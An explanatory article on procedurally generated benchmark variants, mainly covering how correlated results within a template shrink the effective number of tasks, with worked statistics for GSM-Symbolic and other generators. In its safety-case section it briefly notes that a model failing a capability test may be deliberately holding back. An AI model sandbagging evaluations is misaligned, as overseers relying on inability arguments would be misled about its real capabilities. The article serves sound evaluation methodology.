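# Procedurally Generated Task Variants: What They Show About an AI System's Robustness and Its Range of Capabilities

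## Templates, variants and the two questions a test can answer

A procedurally generated task variant is a test item that a computer program writes by filling the blanks in a task template with names, numbers, files or other details. Researchers use these items to test AI systems, above all large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Once the program exists, new items cost almost nothing to produce, and a model is unlikely to have memorised questions written after its training. One template can yield thousands of items, but it is less clear how much a researcher learns from the later ones.

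GSM8K is a widely used collection of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics questions. In one of them, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She has just bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62, and the solver has to find how many balls came in the tube. The worked solution in *Better Think Thrice* (2026) uses two calculations: 31 + 8 + 9 = 48, and 62 − 48 = 14.

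*Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) includes two renumbered copies of the problem. In one, Winnie has 72 blocks, 47 animals and 29 rings, and a tube of balls brings her total to 215 toys, so the tube held 67 balls. In the other, which is in Spanish, Emma looks after a cousin and has 74 blocks, 37 animals and 30 rings. Her total is also 215, so the answer is 74.

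A model that solves all three copies has shown mostly one ability, since the same procedure (add up the toys you know about, subtract from the total) solves each of them. But Emma's copy also takes some Spanish, and Winnie's subtraction, 215 − 148, requires borrowing twice where Sophie's requires it once. A model could know what to add and subtract, solve Sophie's problem, and still get Winnie's wrong.

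### Terms

A *template* is a task with open slots and a rule that computes the correct answer for any filling. The toy problem has slots for the person, the relative, the three counts and the total, and its rule subtracts the sum of the counts from the total. A *variant*, or instance, is one concrete task, made either by filling a template's slots or by rewriting an existing task. A *generator* is a program that produces variants from a template, usually from a random seed. The seed is a starting number that fixes the program's random choices, so anyone who reuses it gets the same variants. In the best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and drew 50 variants from each.

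*Task family* is a looser term. It means a group of tasks that share a template, a source or a solution method. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, sorts its test tasks into families in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Creating a 3×3 crossword and creating a 5×5 crossword belong to the same family, although the larger grid is presumably harder.

A *surface change* does not alter the steps needed to solve the task. Renaming Sophie is a surface change, but it is debatable whether replacing 62 with 215 is one too.

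### How reliably, and how many kinds

A tester may want to know how reliably a system does a certain kind of task, or how many kinds of task it can do. *Robustness*, an aspect of reliability, is how consistently a system that can solve a task still solves it when the task's surface details change. *Breadth* is how many different skills the system has.

The field has long drawn this distinction, under varying names. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses "robustness" for the ability to handle new examples of a single known task or a well-defined set of tasks, and "flexibility" for the ability to handle a broad category of tasks without further human help. Flexibility is more demanding than breadth as defined here, because it includes tasks that the system's designers did not foresee. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*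 (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) also takes difficulty into account. It defines generality as comprehensive performance up to some level of difficulty, so a system that handles many kinds of easy task and no hard ones can still count as general at its level.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering and measures robustness as accuracy after a change in conditions divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. A model that solves 80 tasks as written and 60 of them after a rewording scores 0.75. The paper separates robustness from consistency, which is whether a system gets the same result when it runs the identical task again. This distinction matters for interpreting variants because some failures on a renumbered problem would also have occurred on a second attempt at the original. The paper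 also treats reliability as independent of capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be dependable within its limits.

In a hypothetical example, four systems take a test with ten templates, each for a different skill. Each template has ten variants, so the test has 100 items.

| | Steady | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | Solves all ten variants of all ten templates. Score: 100% | Solves five variants of each of the ten templates. Score: 50% |
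| **Narrow** | Solves all ten variants of five templates and nothing else. Score: 50% | Solves five variants of each of five templates and nothing else. Score: 25% |

The narrow, steady system and the broad, fragile one both score 50%. A company that needs only the narrow system's five skills could deploy it now, but would be unwise to deploy the broad one. Someone worried about misuse might be more concerned about the broad one, because a person who can retry could do a lot with a system that succeeds half the time at everything. A breakdown by template is needed to tell the two systems apart.

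More variants of the same ten templates would make the table's left-to-right comparison, between steady and fragile, more precise, but they would not show whether either system has an eleventh skill. Some benchmark designers account for this in their specifications. *MM-OptBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn planning problems into a form that optimisation software can solve. It requires coverage of different building blocks, such as assignment, precedence and inventory balance, rather than "many surface variants of one formulation template".

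### Why the number of items matters

A test score is an estimate, and three ideas are enough to judge how good it is. The *probability of success* is the share of a template's variants that a model would solve if it could attempt all of them. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts), a statistical critique of GSM-Symbolic, suggests giving each model a separate probability for each template, with chance entering through the names and numbers that fill the slots. The *average score* is the share of items the model solved on the actual test. The *standard error* is the typical distance between that average and the one the model would get on the whole pool of questions the test came from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats that pool as infinite and unseen, and the test as a random draw from it.

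The standard error shrinks as the test grows, but halving it takes four times as many items. If a model scores 80% on 100 unrelated questions, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the usual 95% range is about 72% to 88%. With the same score on 5,000 unrelated questions, the standard error is about 0.6 points and the range is roughly 79% to 81%.

A generator can quickly turn 100 templates into 5,000 questions. Standard software will then report a narrow uncertainty range, whether or not the extra 4,900 questions added any new information, because the calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated.

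The count matters in a different way in arguments about safety. An *inability argument* is the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do a dangerous thing, with the model's failures on tests as evidence. It is one way to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, put the central claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, which corresponds to controls on a model, or because he does not steal, which corresponds to trust in its behaviour. An inability argument corresponds to the robber being an infant who cannot walk yet, and it depends on neither controls nor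 trust. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers then relied mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm.

Testing directly whether a model can develop a biological weapon would be dangerous, so evaluators give it safer proxy tasks and infer from failure on them that it lacks the real-world ability. Goemans and colleagues make explicit that this inference assumes the tasks and test conditions represent real situations. If a model fails a set of tasks about finding software vulnerabilities, for example, the evaluator can conclude that it is poor at finding vulnerabilities in general only if that assumption holds.

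An evaluator might take one break-in task, have a generator change the machine names, passwords and file locations, and report that the model failed all 500 variants. All 500 failures may come from one missing step. If they do, a hint, a better tool or a little more training that supplies the step could turn most of them into successes at once. Most readers will find the 500 failures far more reassuring than a single failure, and that confidence may be misplaced.

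A developer can prove that a model has a capability by showing it succeed, but a failure may only mean that the tester prompted it badly or that the model held back, as *Safety Cases* points out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further, arguing that current evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do but not upper bounds. A large number of failures does not remove this limitation, though it can lead readers to overlook it.

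### The claim in four premises

The case against counting variants as separate evidence of breadth runs as follows.

1. Variants of one template need the same solution steps.
2. A model's results on them are therefore correlated: if it solves one, it will probably solve the others, and if it fails one, it will probably fail the others.
3. Correlated results add less evidence than the same number of results on separate tasks.
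4. So a count of variants overstates the breadth of what a test has covered.

Premise 3 is close to plain arithmetic. Miller describes a scale. At one end, a system gets every question in a group right or every one wrong, so the group counts as a single observation. At the other end, results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, so each question counts as a separate observation. A test's position on the scale depends on its intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from differences between templates.

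His figures include a case very like Sophie and Emma. MGSM has 250 grade-school problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when he treated the questions as unrelated, and 1.62 points, nearly twice as large, when he grouped the translations of each problem together. Results on translations of the same problem evidently tend to match, but not always. If they always matched, the grouped error would have been about three times the ungrouped one.

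That result also supports premise 2, as does a trace of correlation that the ICLR Blogposts critique found in the GSM-Symbolic scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues had divided their 5,000 items into 50 sets, each with one variant of every template. If a model had the same independent chance of solving each item, the scores of the 50 sets should have varied more than they did. The likely reason is that a model nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others, so sets with the same mix of templates get similar scores. This inference is indirect, because the critics had no results for individual templates. Still, people who work with such data now tend to assume the correlation. METR gives less weight to families with many tasks because results within a family are correlated. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which ran 1,000 of the same questions on newer models, computed its error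 bars by resampling the 100 templates instead of the 1,000 questions.

The METR example also shows that premise 2 can hold without premise 1. A 5×5 crossword differs from a 3×3 crossword by more than a refilled slot, yet results on the two are still correlated. Finding an extra step in some variant therefore weakens the case for correlation but does not eliminate it.

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because premise 3 concerns how precisely a test measures an average, while the conclusion concerns how many skills the test covered. The two usually go together, but not for the broad, fragile system in the table, which solves half the variants of every template. Its results don't cluster by template, so statistically all 100 items count in full towards its average, even though the test covered only ten skills. Low correlation therefore doesn't prove breadth,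 since it can also come from one skill that works half the time. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found a related gap when checking whether the top models on ten public leaderboards really were better than their rivals. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, comparisons between models were about as fragile with all 57 subjects as with seven, and Oh remarks that adding tasks does not cure instability when the tasks resemble one another. This is only an analogy, because Oh studied rankings rather than the range of a single model, but there too a longer list of tasks gave less support than its length suggested.

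Critics most often dispute premise 1. Mirzadeh and colleagues state explicitly that only names and values change between variants, while the reasoning steps stay the same. The ICLR Blogposts critique uses the toy problem to challenge this. In the original question about Sophie, the total is 62 and the answer is 14. The GSM-Symbolic template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the answer from between 85 and 200, so it can never generate the original question, and every variant involves harder arithmetic. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) later compared the full set of variants with the 100 originals and found that numbers in the variants tended to be larger. The paper disputes premise 1 but accepts premise 2, since it holds that results from one template should not be treated as independent.

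How much the objection matters depends on what counts as a step. If "subtract the known toys from the total" is one step, Sophie's and Winnie's problems test the same skill. But if borrowing is a separate step, a child who has learned to subtract only two-digit numbers will solve Sophie's problem and fail Winnie's, because the two problems test different skills.

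## How generators produce variants

Whether a variant of the toy subtraction problem requires borrowing depends on which numbers the template's author lets the generator choose. Anyone who builds a generator must decide what to vary, how to draw the new values, how to compute the correct answer, and how to catch variants that make no sense. Word-problem templates, rewritten programs and seeded environments handle these choices differently.

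### Symbolic templates

To make each GSM-Symbolic template, Mirzadeh and colleagues took a question from the GSM8K test set, marked the names and numbers that could change, listed the values each could take, and wrote conditions that the values had to meet together. A common condition is divisibility, which keeps the answer a whole number.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one of these templates in full. A cook can peel N1 pieces of some food a minute and sauté N2 pieces in T minutes, and the solver has to find how long she needs to peel and sauté TOTAL pieces. Her name and the food (shrimps, onions, clams and so on) come from lists. The numbers come from these ranges:

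| Slot | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| N1, pieces peeled per minute | 4, 5, 6 … 15 |
| N2, pieces per batch in the pan | 20, 25, 30 … 50 |
| T, minutes per batch | 5, 6, 7 … 20 |
| TOTAL, pieces to cook | 60, 70, 80 … 200 |

Both N1 and N2 must divide TOTAL. The answer is TOTAL/N1 + (TOTAL/N2) × T, which is the peeling time plus the number of batches times the minutes per batch. Suppose the generator draws Claire, onions, N1 = 8, N2 = 40, T = 12 and TOTAL = 120. Both 8 and 40 divide 120, so the question is valid. Claire peels for 15 minutes and cooks three batches in 36 minutes, so the answer is 51.

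The four number slots allow 20,160 combinations, but only 2,096 satisfy both conditions. Totals of 110, 130, 170 and 190 can never appear because no allowed batch size divides them. With ten names and ten foods, the template would still yield more than 200,000 different questions, all solvable with the same formula.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to confirm that none of the original values remained in the template's text, that those values met the conditions, and that the answer rule reproduced the original answer. People then read ten random variants of each template. After testing all the models, the team did another manual review of the questions that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

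Template-based test items predate today's chatbots. HANS (2019) filled sentence patterns with different words to test whether language models judged that one sentence follows from another merely because the two share words. CheckList (2020) gave testers a general tool for writing such patterns. Mondorf and colleagues point out that most templates of that period varied only the words, so the right answer could usually stay the same. Functional versions of MATH, a collection of competition problems, turned problems into code that computes a new answer for new inputs. *VAR-MATH* (2025) uses the same approach, with up to five variants per problem and about 430 questions in total. Under its recommended scoring, a model earns credit for a problem only if it solves every variant.

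Most of these tests draw their variants at random, but a tester can also search for hard ones. Mondorf and colleagues changed one slot in a template at a time and kept the values that made a model's written solution differ most from its correct solutions to other variants of that template. The drop in scores from the original problems was up to five times as large on these variants as on random ones. A test's difficulty therefore depends on how the variants are chosen as well as on the template and its ranges, so a robustness score means little unless the tester also reports the selection method.

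### Rewriting a program

A capture-the-flag exercise is a security puzzle in which the solver exploits a weakness planted in a program to recover a secret string called the flag. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) presents Evolve-CTF, a tool that turns one Python exercise into a family of 24 versions. The tool starts from a finished program instead of a template with slots, and rewrites the code so that it looks different but does the same thing.

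The tool can rename everything in the program. It can also add loops, conditionals, functions or comments that have no effect, or all four at once. Finally, it can pass the result through PyObfuscator, separate software that scrambles names, encrypts text and compresses the code. There are two options for renaming (yes or no), six for additions (none, one of the four kinds, or all four) and two for obfuscation (yes or no), which gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions of each exercise. One of these is the unchanged original, so each family contains 23 new versions.

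The tool randomly selects details such as where to add a loop and how many loops to nest inside it. The outermost loop never runs, but its condition can be so convoluted that this is hard to see. The tool may also reuse the program's own variable names inside the dead code, which makes the code more confusing without changing what the program does.

The rewritten program still does what it did before, so the tool doesn't need to compute a new answer. It only has to check that the weakness is still there, by running a known solution on each new version. Honarvar and colleagues began with 38 exercises from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. They kept the 21 that four leading models could reliably solve, reasoning that a harder version of an unsolved exercise would teach them little. They then dropped five more. Some contained deliberate syntax errors that the tool could not read,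 and others had a supplied solution, which the check needs, that was faulty or that a computer could not run. The tool produced 384 versions from the remaining 16 exercises.

A version with a known solution is solvable, but it may be harder than the original or need extra steps. For example, a solver may have to unpack an obfuscated program before reading it, which the original exercise did not require. Honarvar and colleagues present the families as a test of whether a model that can solve an exercise relies on familiar names and layout, and they state that the families do not test new security skills. Their selection removed the exercises that models could not do, which suits that purpose but would weaken an argument that models lack an ability.

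### Seeds and parameters in interactive environments

In a game or a simulated computer, the generator produces a starting situation for an agent to act in. In a generated platform game, the seed might fix the level's layout, the background, and where and when enemies appear. The controls, rules and goal stay the same from level to level. Two runs with the same seed can still give different results if the agent picks its actions partly at random.

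AndroidWorld, which tests agents on a simulated phone, and WorkArena, which tests them on office software in a web browser, fill slots much as GSM-Symbolic does. A phone task might ask the agent to save a contact, with the seed supplying the name and number. A web task might ask it to order some quantity of a certain laptop. Setup code prepares the phone or website before the agent starts, and a checking program inspects the result afterward, for example by looking for the contact in the phone's records. Each task has a test of the final state instead of a formula for the answer, so the agent can reach that state by any route.

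DiscoGen, described in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to machine-learning research. It generates tasks in which an AI agent devises part of a learning algorithm, and a short configuration file defines each task. In the paper's example, the agent has to write the network and the loss function (the formula that training aims to minimise) for a program that learns to play games and control simulated robots. The agent can experiment in two environments, Ant and Freeway. DiscoGen builds the final test only after the agent has finished. The test trains the agent's algorithm from scratch in two other environments, Pusher and Craftax.

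A task like this has no stored answer, so the score is the algorithm's measured performance. Each task has at least one valid solution, because the agent could always reimplement the standard component that DiscoGen removed.

### Counting items and counting templates

A generator's authors can report either how many items it produces or how many things they wrote by hand. The figures differ widely:

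| Test | Hand-made starting points | Items | Items per starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 100 templates | 5,000 | 50 |
| *VAR-MATH* | at least 86 problems | about 430 | up to 5 |
| Experiments by Mondorf and colleagues | 300 templates from three collections | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| Evolve-CTF | 16 exercises | 384 | 24 |
| DiscoGen | 14 research areas | 99,299,115,384 | from 900 to 97 billion |

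DiscoGen's total comes from a formula. Each research area has some number of modules (m), which are parts of the algorithm that the agent may have to write, some number of datasets (d), and one or more backends (b), which are alternative versions of the underlying code. The number of tasks in an area is

2 × 3 × b × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1).

Take an area with one backend, four modules and five datasets.

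- **Modules.** Each module is either open to the agent or fixed, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. One of them leaves the agent nothing to write, so 15 remain.
- **Datasets.** Each dataset serves for practice, serves for the final test, or goes unused, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A task needs at least one dataset for practice and one for the test. Of the 243, 32 have no practice dataset and 32 have no test dataset. The combination with every dataset unused falls into both groups, so the calculation adds it back once: 243 − 32 − 32 + 1 = 180.
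- **Settings.** The agent starts either from an empty file or from working code, and its goal is high performance, low energy use or speed. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 settings.

This area has 15 × 180 × 6 = 16,200 tasks. A fifth module would raise the count to 33,480. Adding a sixth dataset instead would raise it to 54,180, so a programmer can increase the count by almost 38,000 with one dataset.

The figure of 16,200 correctly counts distinct configuration files, but it doesn't count skills. If an agent practises on datasets A and B and is tested on C, that is one task, and swapping B and C makes another. Opening the same module with a goal of speed instead of performance makes a third. Goldie and colleagues used only the performance goal in their own experiments, which cuts the 16,200 to 5,400, and those remaining tasks may still resemble one another.

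The 99 billion tasks are also spread unevenly across research areas. One area, in which several agents learn at once, has 17 datasets and supplies 98% of the tasks, while predicting greenhouse gases supplies 900. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and recommend choosing a research area first and then a task within it. An error in their table shows how much these totals depend on careful counting. The table lists three backends for predicting the paths of road users, but its figure of 1,080 tasks corresponds to one backend, and three would give 3,240.

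The same paper compares DiscoGen's roughly 100 billion tasks with hand-made benchmarks that have between 7 and 75. A fairer comparison would start from what people built for DiscoGen, which is 14 areas with a total of 60 modules and 97 datasets, counting repeats across areas. That collection is still large and varied, and probably broader than several of the hand-made benchmarks, but by tens of items rather than billions.

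Goldie and colleagues do offer evidence that the tasks differ from one another. They ranked three language models and a standard algorithm on a hand-picked set of tasks and found that the rankings on different tasks correlated at only about 0.4 on average, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Rankings also changed between the practice and test datasets, which suggests that a new dataset can be more than a surface change. I would not use either result to defend the large number, though.

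Rankings of four entrants are noisy, and each task in the comparison opened a different module or came from a different area. Most of the 99 billion tasks differ from one another far less than these do.

### Where generators break

A mistake in a template can spoil every variant, whereas a mistyped answer in a hand-written test spoils only one item. *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, reports that existing mathematical benchmarks are known to contain up to 5–10% labelling and formatting errors. The researchers found two such errors in questions they wanted to use as starting points, including an integral with 1/7 where 1/8 belonged, and corrected both before generating anything. They argue that generating items by algorithm makes errors in individual items much less likely. That is reasonable when the starting question and the rule are right, but the generator copies any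 error in either one into the variants.

Some faulty answer rules give wrong answers only for certain values. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) inspected a version of GSM-Symbolic that earlier work had used and found answer rules that cut off the decimal part of a result where the question called for ordinary division or rounding. Such a rule gives the right answer for 12 ÷ 4 = 3. But if the calculation is 11 ÷ 4 = 2.75 and the question asks for the nearest whole number, the rule gives 2 instead of 3. A model that solves every variant correctly would then be marked wrong on some of them and look fragile.

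Conditions matter for a similar reason. If the toy template chose each number independently, it could produce 90 blocks, 90 animals, 90 rings and a total of 120 toys, leaving the tube with −150 balls. A condition that ties the total to its parts prevents this, but the template's author has to think of it.

Ambiguity is harder for a program to catch. For one version of their test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark to each problem that was not supposed to affect the answer, such as a note that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. They did not release that set, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* used a language model to write 945 similar remarks. A second model audited them and classified only 117 as irrelevant. One rejected remark mentioned that the items had cost €12 each the month before, which left two prices a solver might use. The model that wrote the remarks accepted about 36%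 of them on review, compared with the auditor's 12%, so the share of bad items is uncertain. Both figures are low enough to show that instructing a model to leave the answer unchanged does not guarantee that it will.

A template's value ranges can be wrong even when every item it generates is valid. The template for Sophie's toys, for example, cannot produce the original question about Sophie. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the original values met a template's conditions, but such a check misses this problem if the conditions do not include the ranges. The ICLR Blogposts critique proposed ranges that include the original values, such as 10 to 100 for the total and 4 to 40 for the balls. The new range for the balls is also more plausible for one tube.

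Mirzadeh and colleagues explain that they widened the ranges somewhat because the conditions eliminate many values and each template had to yield enough variants. This was not always necessary. With TOTAL capped at 100, the cooking template would still have 688 valid sets of numbers, far more than 50. Mirzadeh and colleagues also counted digits and found more three-digit answers than in GSM8K, but judged the overall change insignificant. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the questions shifted upward, with a gap of up to 12 percentage points between the two distributions. Both teams found a shift towards larger numbers, but they disagree about whether it matters. A generator's author can avoid the dispute by drawing values from a range centred on the original ones and publishing both distributions.

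Broken variants do the most harm in tests that models are expected to fail. Mirzadeh and colleagues could use the models' successes to find suspect questions, since a question that almost no model answers correctly may have a wrong answer key. If every model scores zero on a dangerous task, that method cannot distinguish an impossible variant from a hard one, and both count as failures. Running a known solution on every variant, as Evolve-CTF does, is more reliable for such tasks, but someone must already have a solution.

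## How much each further variant adds to a capability estimate

The 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic come from only 100 templates, so even if every question is valid, the fiftieth variant of a template adds less to the estimate of a model's score than a question from a new template would. The more closely results within a template agree, the less each further variant adds, and survey statisticians worked out the formula for this decades ago.

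### The variance of an average over variants

A test with T templates and m variants of each has Tm items. An item scores 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the model solves a random variant of a random template, the variance of one item's score (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p).

The variance of the average score depends on how the scores are correlated. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) includes a short proof for a single group of correlated answers, which extends easily to T groups.

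1. Each item contributes its own variance, which gives Tm × p(1 − p).
2. Two variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together. Their covariance, which measures this tendency, is ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between them. Each template has m(m − 1) such pairs, counting both orders, so the T templates contribute Tm(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p).
3. Items from different templates contribute nothing further, provided that the templates are independent draws.
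4. The sum is the variance of the number of correct answers. Dividing it by (Tm)² gives the variance of the average.

The result is

variance of the average = p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (Tm).

With unrelated items, the variance would be p(1 − p)/(Tm). The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, the amount by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of items by it gives the *effective number of tasks*, the number of unrelated tasks that would produce an equally precise average:

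effective number = Tm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = T / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

In the second form, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero as m grows, so the effective number approaches T/ρ but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.5, each template counts as at most two unrelated tasks, however many variants it has.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows more slowly than the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a design effect of 1.5 widens a 95% range by about 22.5%. The paper also recommends using the average group size for m when groups differ in size, which is a reasonable approximation.

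### What ρ measures

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation from Miller's scale. If each template has its own probability of success, ρ is the variance of those probabilities divided by the total variance, p(1 − p). It is 0 when every template has the same probability, and 1 when the model always solves some templates and never the others.

Three of the hypothetical systems from the start, each tested on ten variants of ten templates, have different values of ρ:

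| System | Score | ρ | Design effect | Effective tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and steady: always solves five templates, never the others | 50% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Narrow and fragile: solves half the variants of five templates, none of the others | 25% | 1/3 | 4 | 25 |
| Broad and fragile: has a 50% chance on every variant | 50% | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The first and last systems have the same score, but the standard error is about 16 points for the first and 5 for the last. The fourth system solves everything, so its results don't vary and can't be used to estimate ρ.

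Real tests show the same contrast. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute, compares two groups of questions, one about small tables of penguin data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. A set of models averaged about 83% on each group. On the penguin questions, the models' results varied less between repeated attempts at the same question and more from one question to another. Repeated attempts therefore had a higher ρ on the penguin questions, and a tester would learn less from each repeat.

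So ρ depends on both the model and the set of templates, and is not fixed for a given generator. Widening a template's number ranges might lower ρ for a model that makes arithmetic slips but leave it unchanged for one that makes none.

### An estimate for GSM-Symbolic

Estimating ρ normally requires a record of which items the model solved. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) lacked this record when they wrote an earlier version of their critique of GSM-Symbolic, but the published averages are enough for a rough estimate. Mirzadeh and colleagues report each model's mean score over the 50 sets and the standard deviation, s, of the 50 scores. Neither they nor their critics report ρ, so the calculation below is new.

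Because every set uses the same 100 templates, differences between templates can't make one set's score differ from another's. Only variation within templates can do that, and it makes up a share 1 − ρ of the total. The variance of the set scores should then be (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/T. Setting this equal to s² and solving for ρ gives

ρ = 1 − T s² / [p(1 − p)].

OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.87 points. In the formula, T s² is 100 × 0.0187² = 0.0350 and p(1 − p) is 0.949 × 0.051 = 0.0484, so ρ ≈ 0.28. With 50 variants per template, the design effect is about 14.6, and the 5,000 questions provide about as much information as 340 unrelated ones. Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model from Google, averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.99 points. Its ρ is about 0.46, its design effect about 23.5, and its effective number of tasks about 213.

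The formula assumes that the generator drew the variants independently and that only the template links one result to another. It is also sensitive to errors in s, because it squares s, and a standard deviation computed from 50 scores is typically off by about 10%. If the set scores follow a bell curve, the 95% range for Gemma2-9b-it's ρ is 0.16 (about 570 effective tasks) to 0.62 (about 160). GPT-4o's range is 0 to 0.50, so its figures alone don't rule out that all 5,000 questions count in full.

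The other models make that unlikely, because the formula gives a positive ρ for all 25 models in the table, from 0.18 to 0.62. These results aren't independent, since every model answered the same questions. The table is also flawed, because it gives five base models exactly the same mean and standard deviation as their instruction-tuned versions. Gemma2-9b-it belongs to one of these pairs, so its figures may describe the base model. Counting each pair once leaves 20 results with a median ρ of about 0.45.

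For Gemma2-9b-it, the formula then shows how precision would have changed with the number of variants:

| Variants per template | Questions | Effective tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 200 | 137 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 176 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 195 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 213 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 218 | 2.8 |

The first 400 extra questions reduce the standard error by one point. The next 4,500 reduce it by less than a third of a point, and another 95,000 would make almost no difference.

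The value of each new variant follows from the same formula. Going from m to m + 1 variants adds

(1 − ρ) / ([1 + (m − 1)ρ] × [1 + mρ])

effective tasks per template. At ρ = 0.46, the second variant is worth 0.37 of an unrelated task, the tenth about 0.02 and the fiftieth 0.001. At GPT-4o's ρ of 0.28 the second is worth 0.57 and the fiftieth still less than 0.004. If a model had Gemma2-9b-it's ρ on the 300 templates that Mondorf and colleagues used, their 300,000 questions would be worth about 650 unrelated ones.

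### These templates, or templates like them

The model answered 5,000 different questions, and for some purposes every answer counts in full, so treating them as 213 may seem wrong.

A publisher that sells worksheets made from exactly these 100 templates might want to know how often Gemma2-9b-it would solve them. The templates are fixed and only the names and numbers vary, so the standard error is 2.99/√50, or about 0.4 points, and the 95% range is roughly 78.3% to 79.9%.

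A second publisher wants to know how the model handles grade-school word problems like those in GSM8K. For this purpose the 100 templates are themselves a sample, and a different 100 would have given a different average, however many variants each had. The standard error is about 2.8 points, and the range is roughly 73.6% to 84.6%, nearly seven times as wide.

Software that treats the 5,000 questions as unrelated reports a standard error of about 0.6 points. This is too large for the first publisher because it includes differences between templates, which add no uncertainty to a claim about a fixed list. It is far too small for the second because it treats those differences as if they averaged out over 5,000 independent draws, when there were only 100. A high ρ makes the first publisher's estimate more precise, because when most of the variation lies between templates, little is left within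 them to affect the average over a fixed set.

NIST calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. In its analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a science exam, NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Part of the dispute over whether models really do worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K comes from the choice between these two quantities.

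In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the same problem in research on language, and called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Experimenters tested people on a few dozen words and generalized the result to the whole language, but their statistics accounted only for differences between people, not between words. The effect might have vanished with a different list of words. Templates correspond to Clark's words, so a tester who adds variants without adding templates is like an experimenter who recruits more people to read the same list.

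The design effect comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, whose 1965 textbook defined it as an estimate's actual variance divided by the variance it would have under a simple random sample of the same size. Interviewing several households on one street saves money, but neighbours resemble one another, so ten interviews there give less information about a city than ten spread across it.

In ecology, Stuart Hurlbert called the corresponding mistake pseudoreplication. One form of it is pooling repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they were independent replicates. For example, a researcher who adds fertiliser to one pond and takes 50 water samples from it has treated only one pond. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models' cultural values, cites this form of pseudoreplication as the reason for using each scenario as the unit of analysis.

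The economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues argue that correlation within groups doesn't settle whether an analyst should adjust for clustering, because the answer depends on how the groups were chosen for the study. Two publishers can therefore correctly report different standard errors for the same 5,000 answers.

The larger standard error describes uncertainty about a wider range of questions only if the templates are a random sample of that range. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose their 100 questions at random from GSM8K's test set. But the 16 exercises in Evolve-CTF are ones that leading models could already solve, so results on them give a biased estimate of performance on hacking exercises in general, and a larger standard error doesn't correct that bias.

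### Working from item-level results

With a record of every item, a tester can get the standard error without first estimating ρ. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which takes three steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from every score.
2. Add up these differences within each template and square each template's sum.
3. Add the squares, take the square root, and divide by the total number of items.

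If a system passes or fails a template's variants together, the differences for that template have the same sign and add up to a large sum. If the results are unrelated, positive and negative differences mostly cancel. The formula doesn't need a value for ρ, and it works when templates have different numbers of variants.

When every template has the same number of variants, a simpler calculation gives almost the same result. The tester averages the scores for each template's variants and computes an ordinary standard error from the T averages. GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 scores become 100 averages. A fifty-first variant of each template helps so little because it makes each average only slightly more precise and doesn't add another one.

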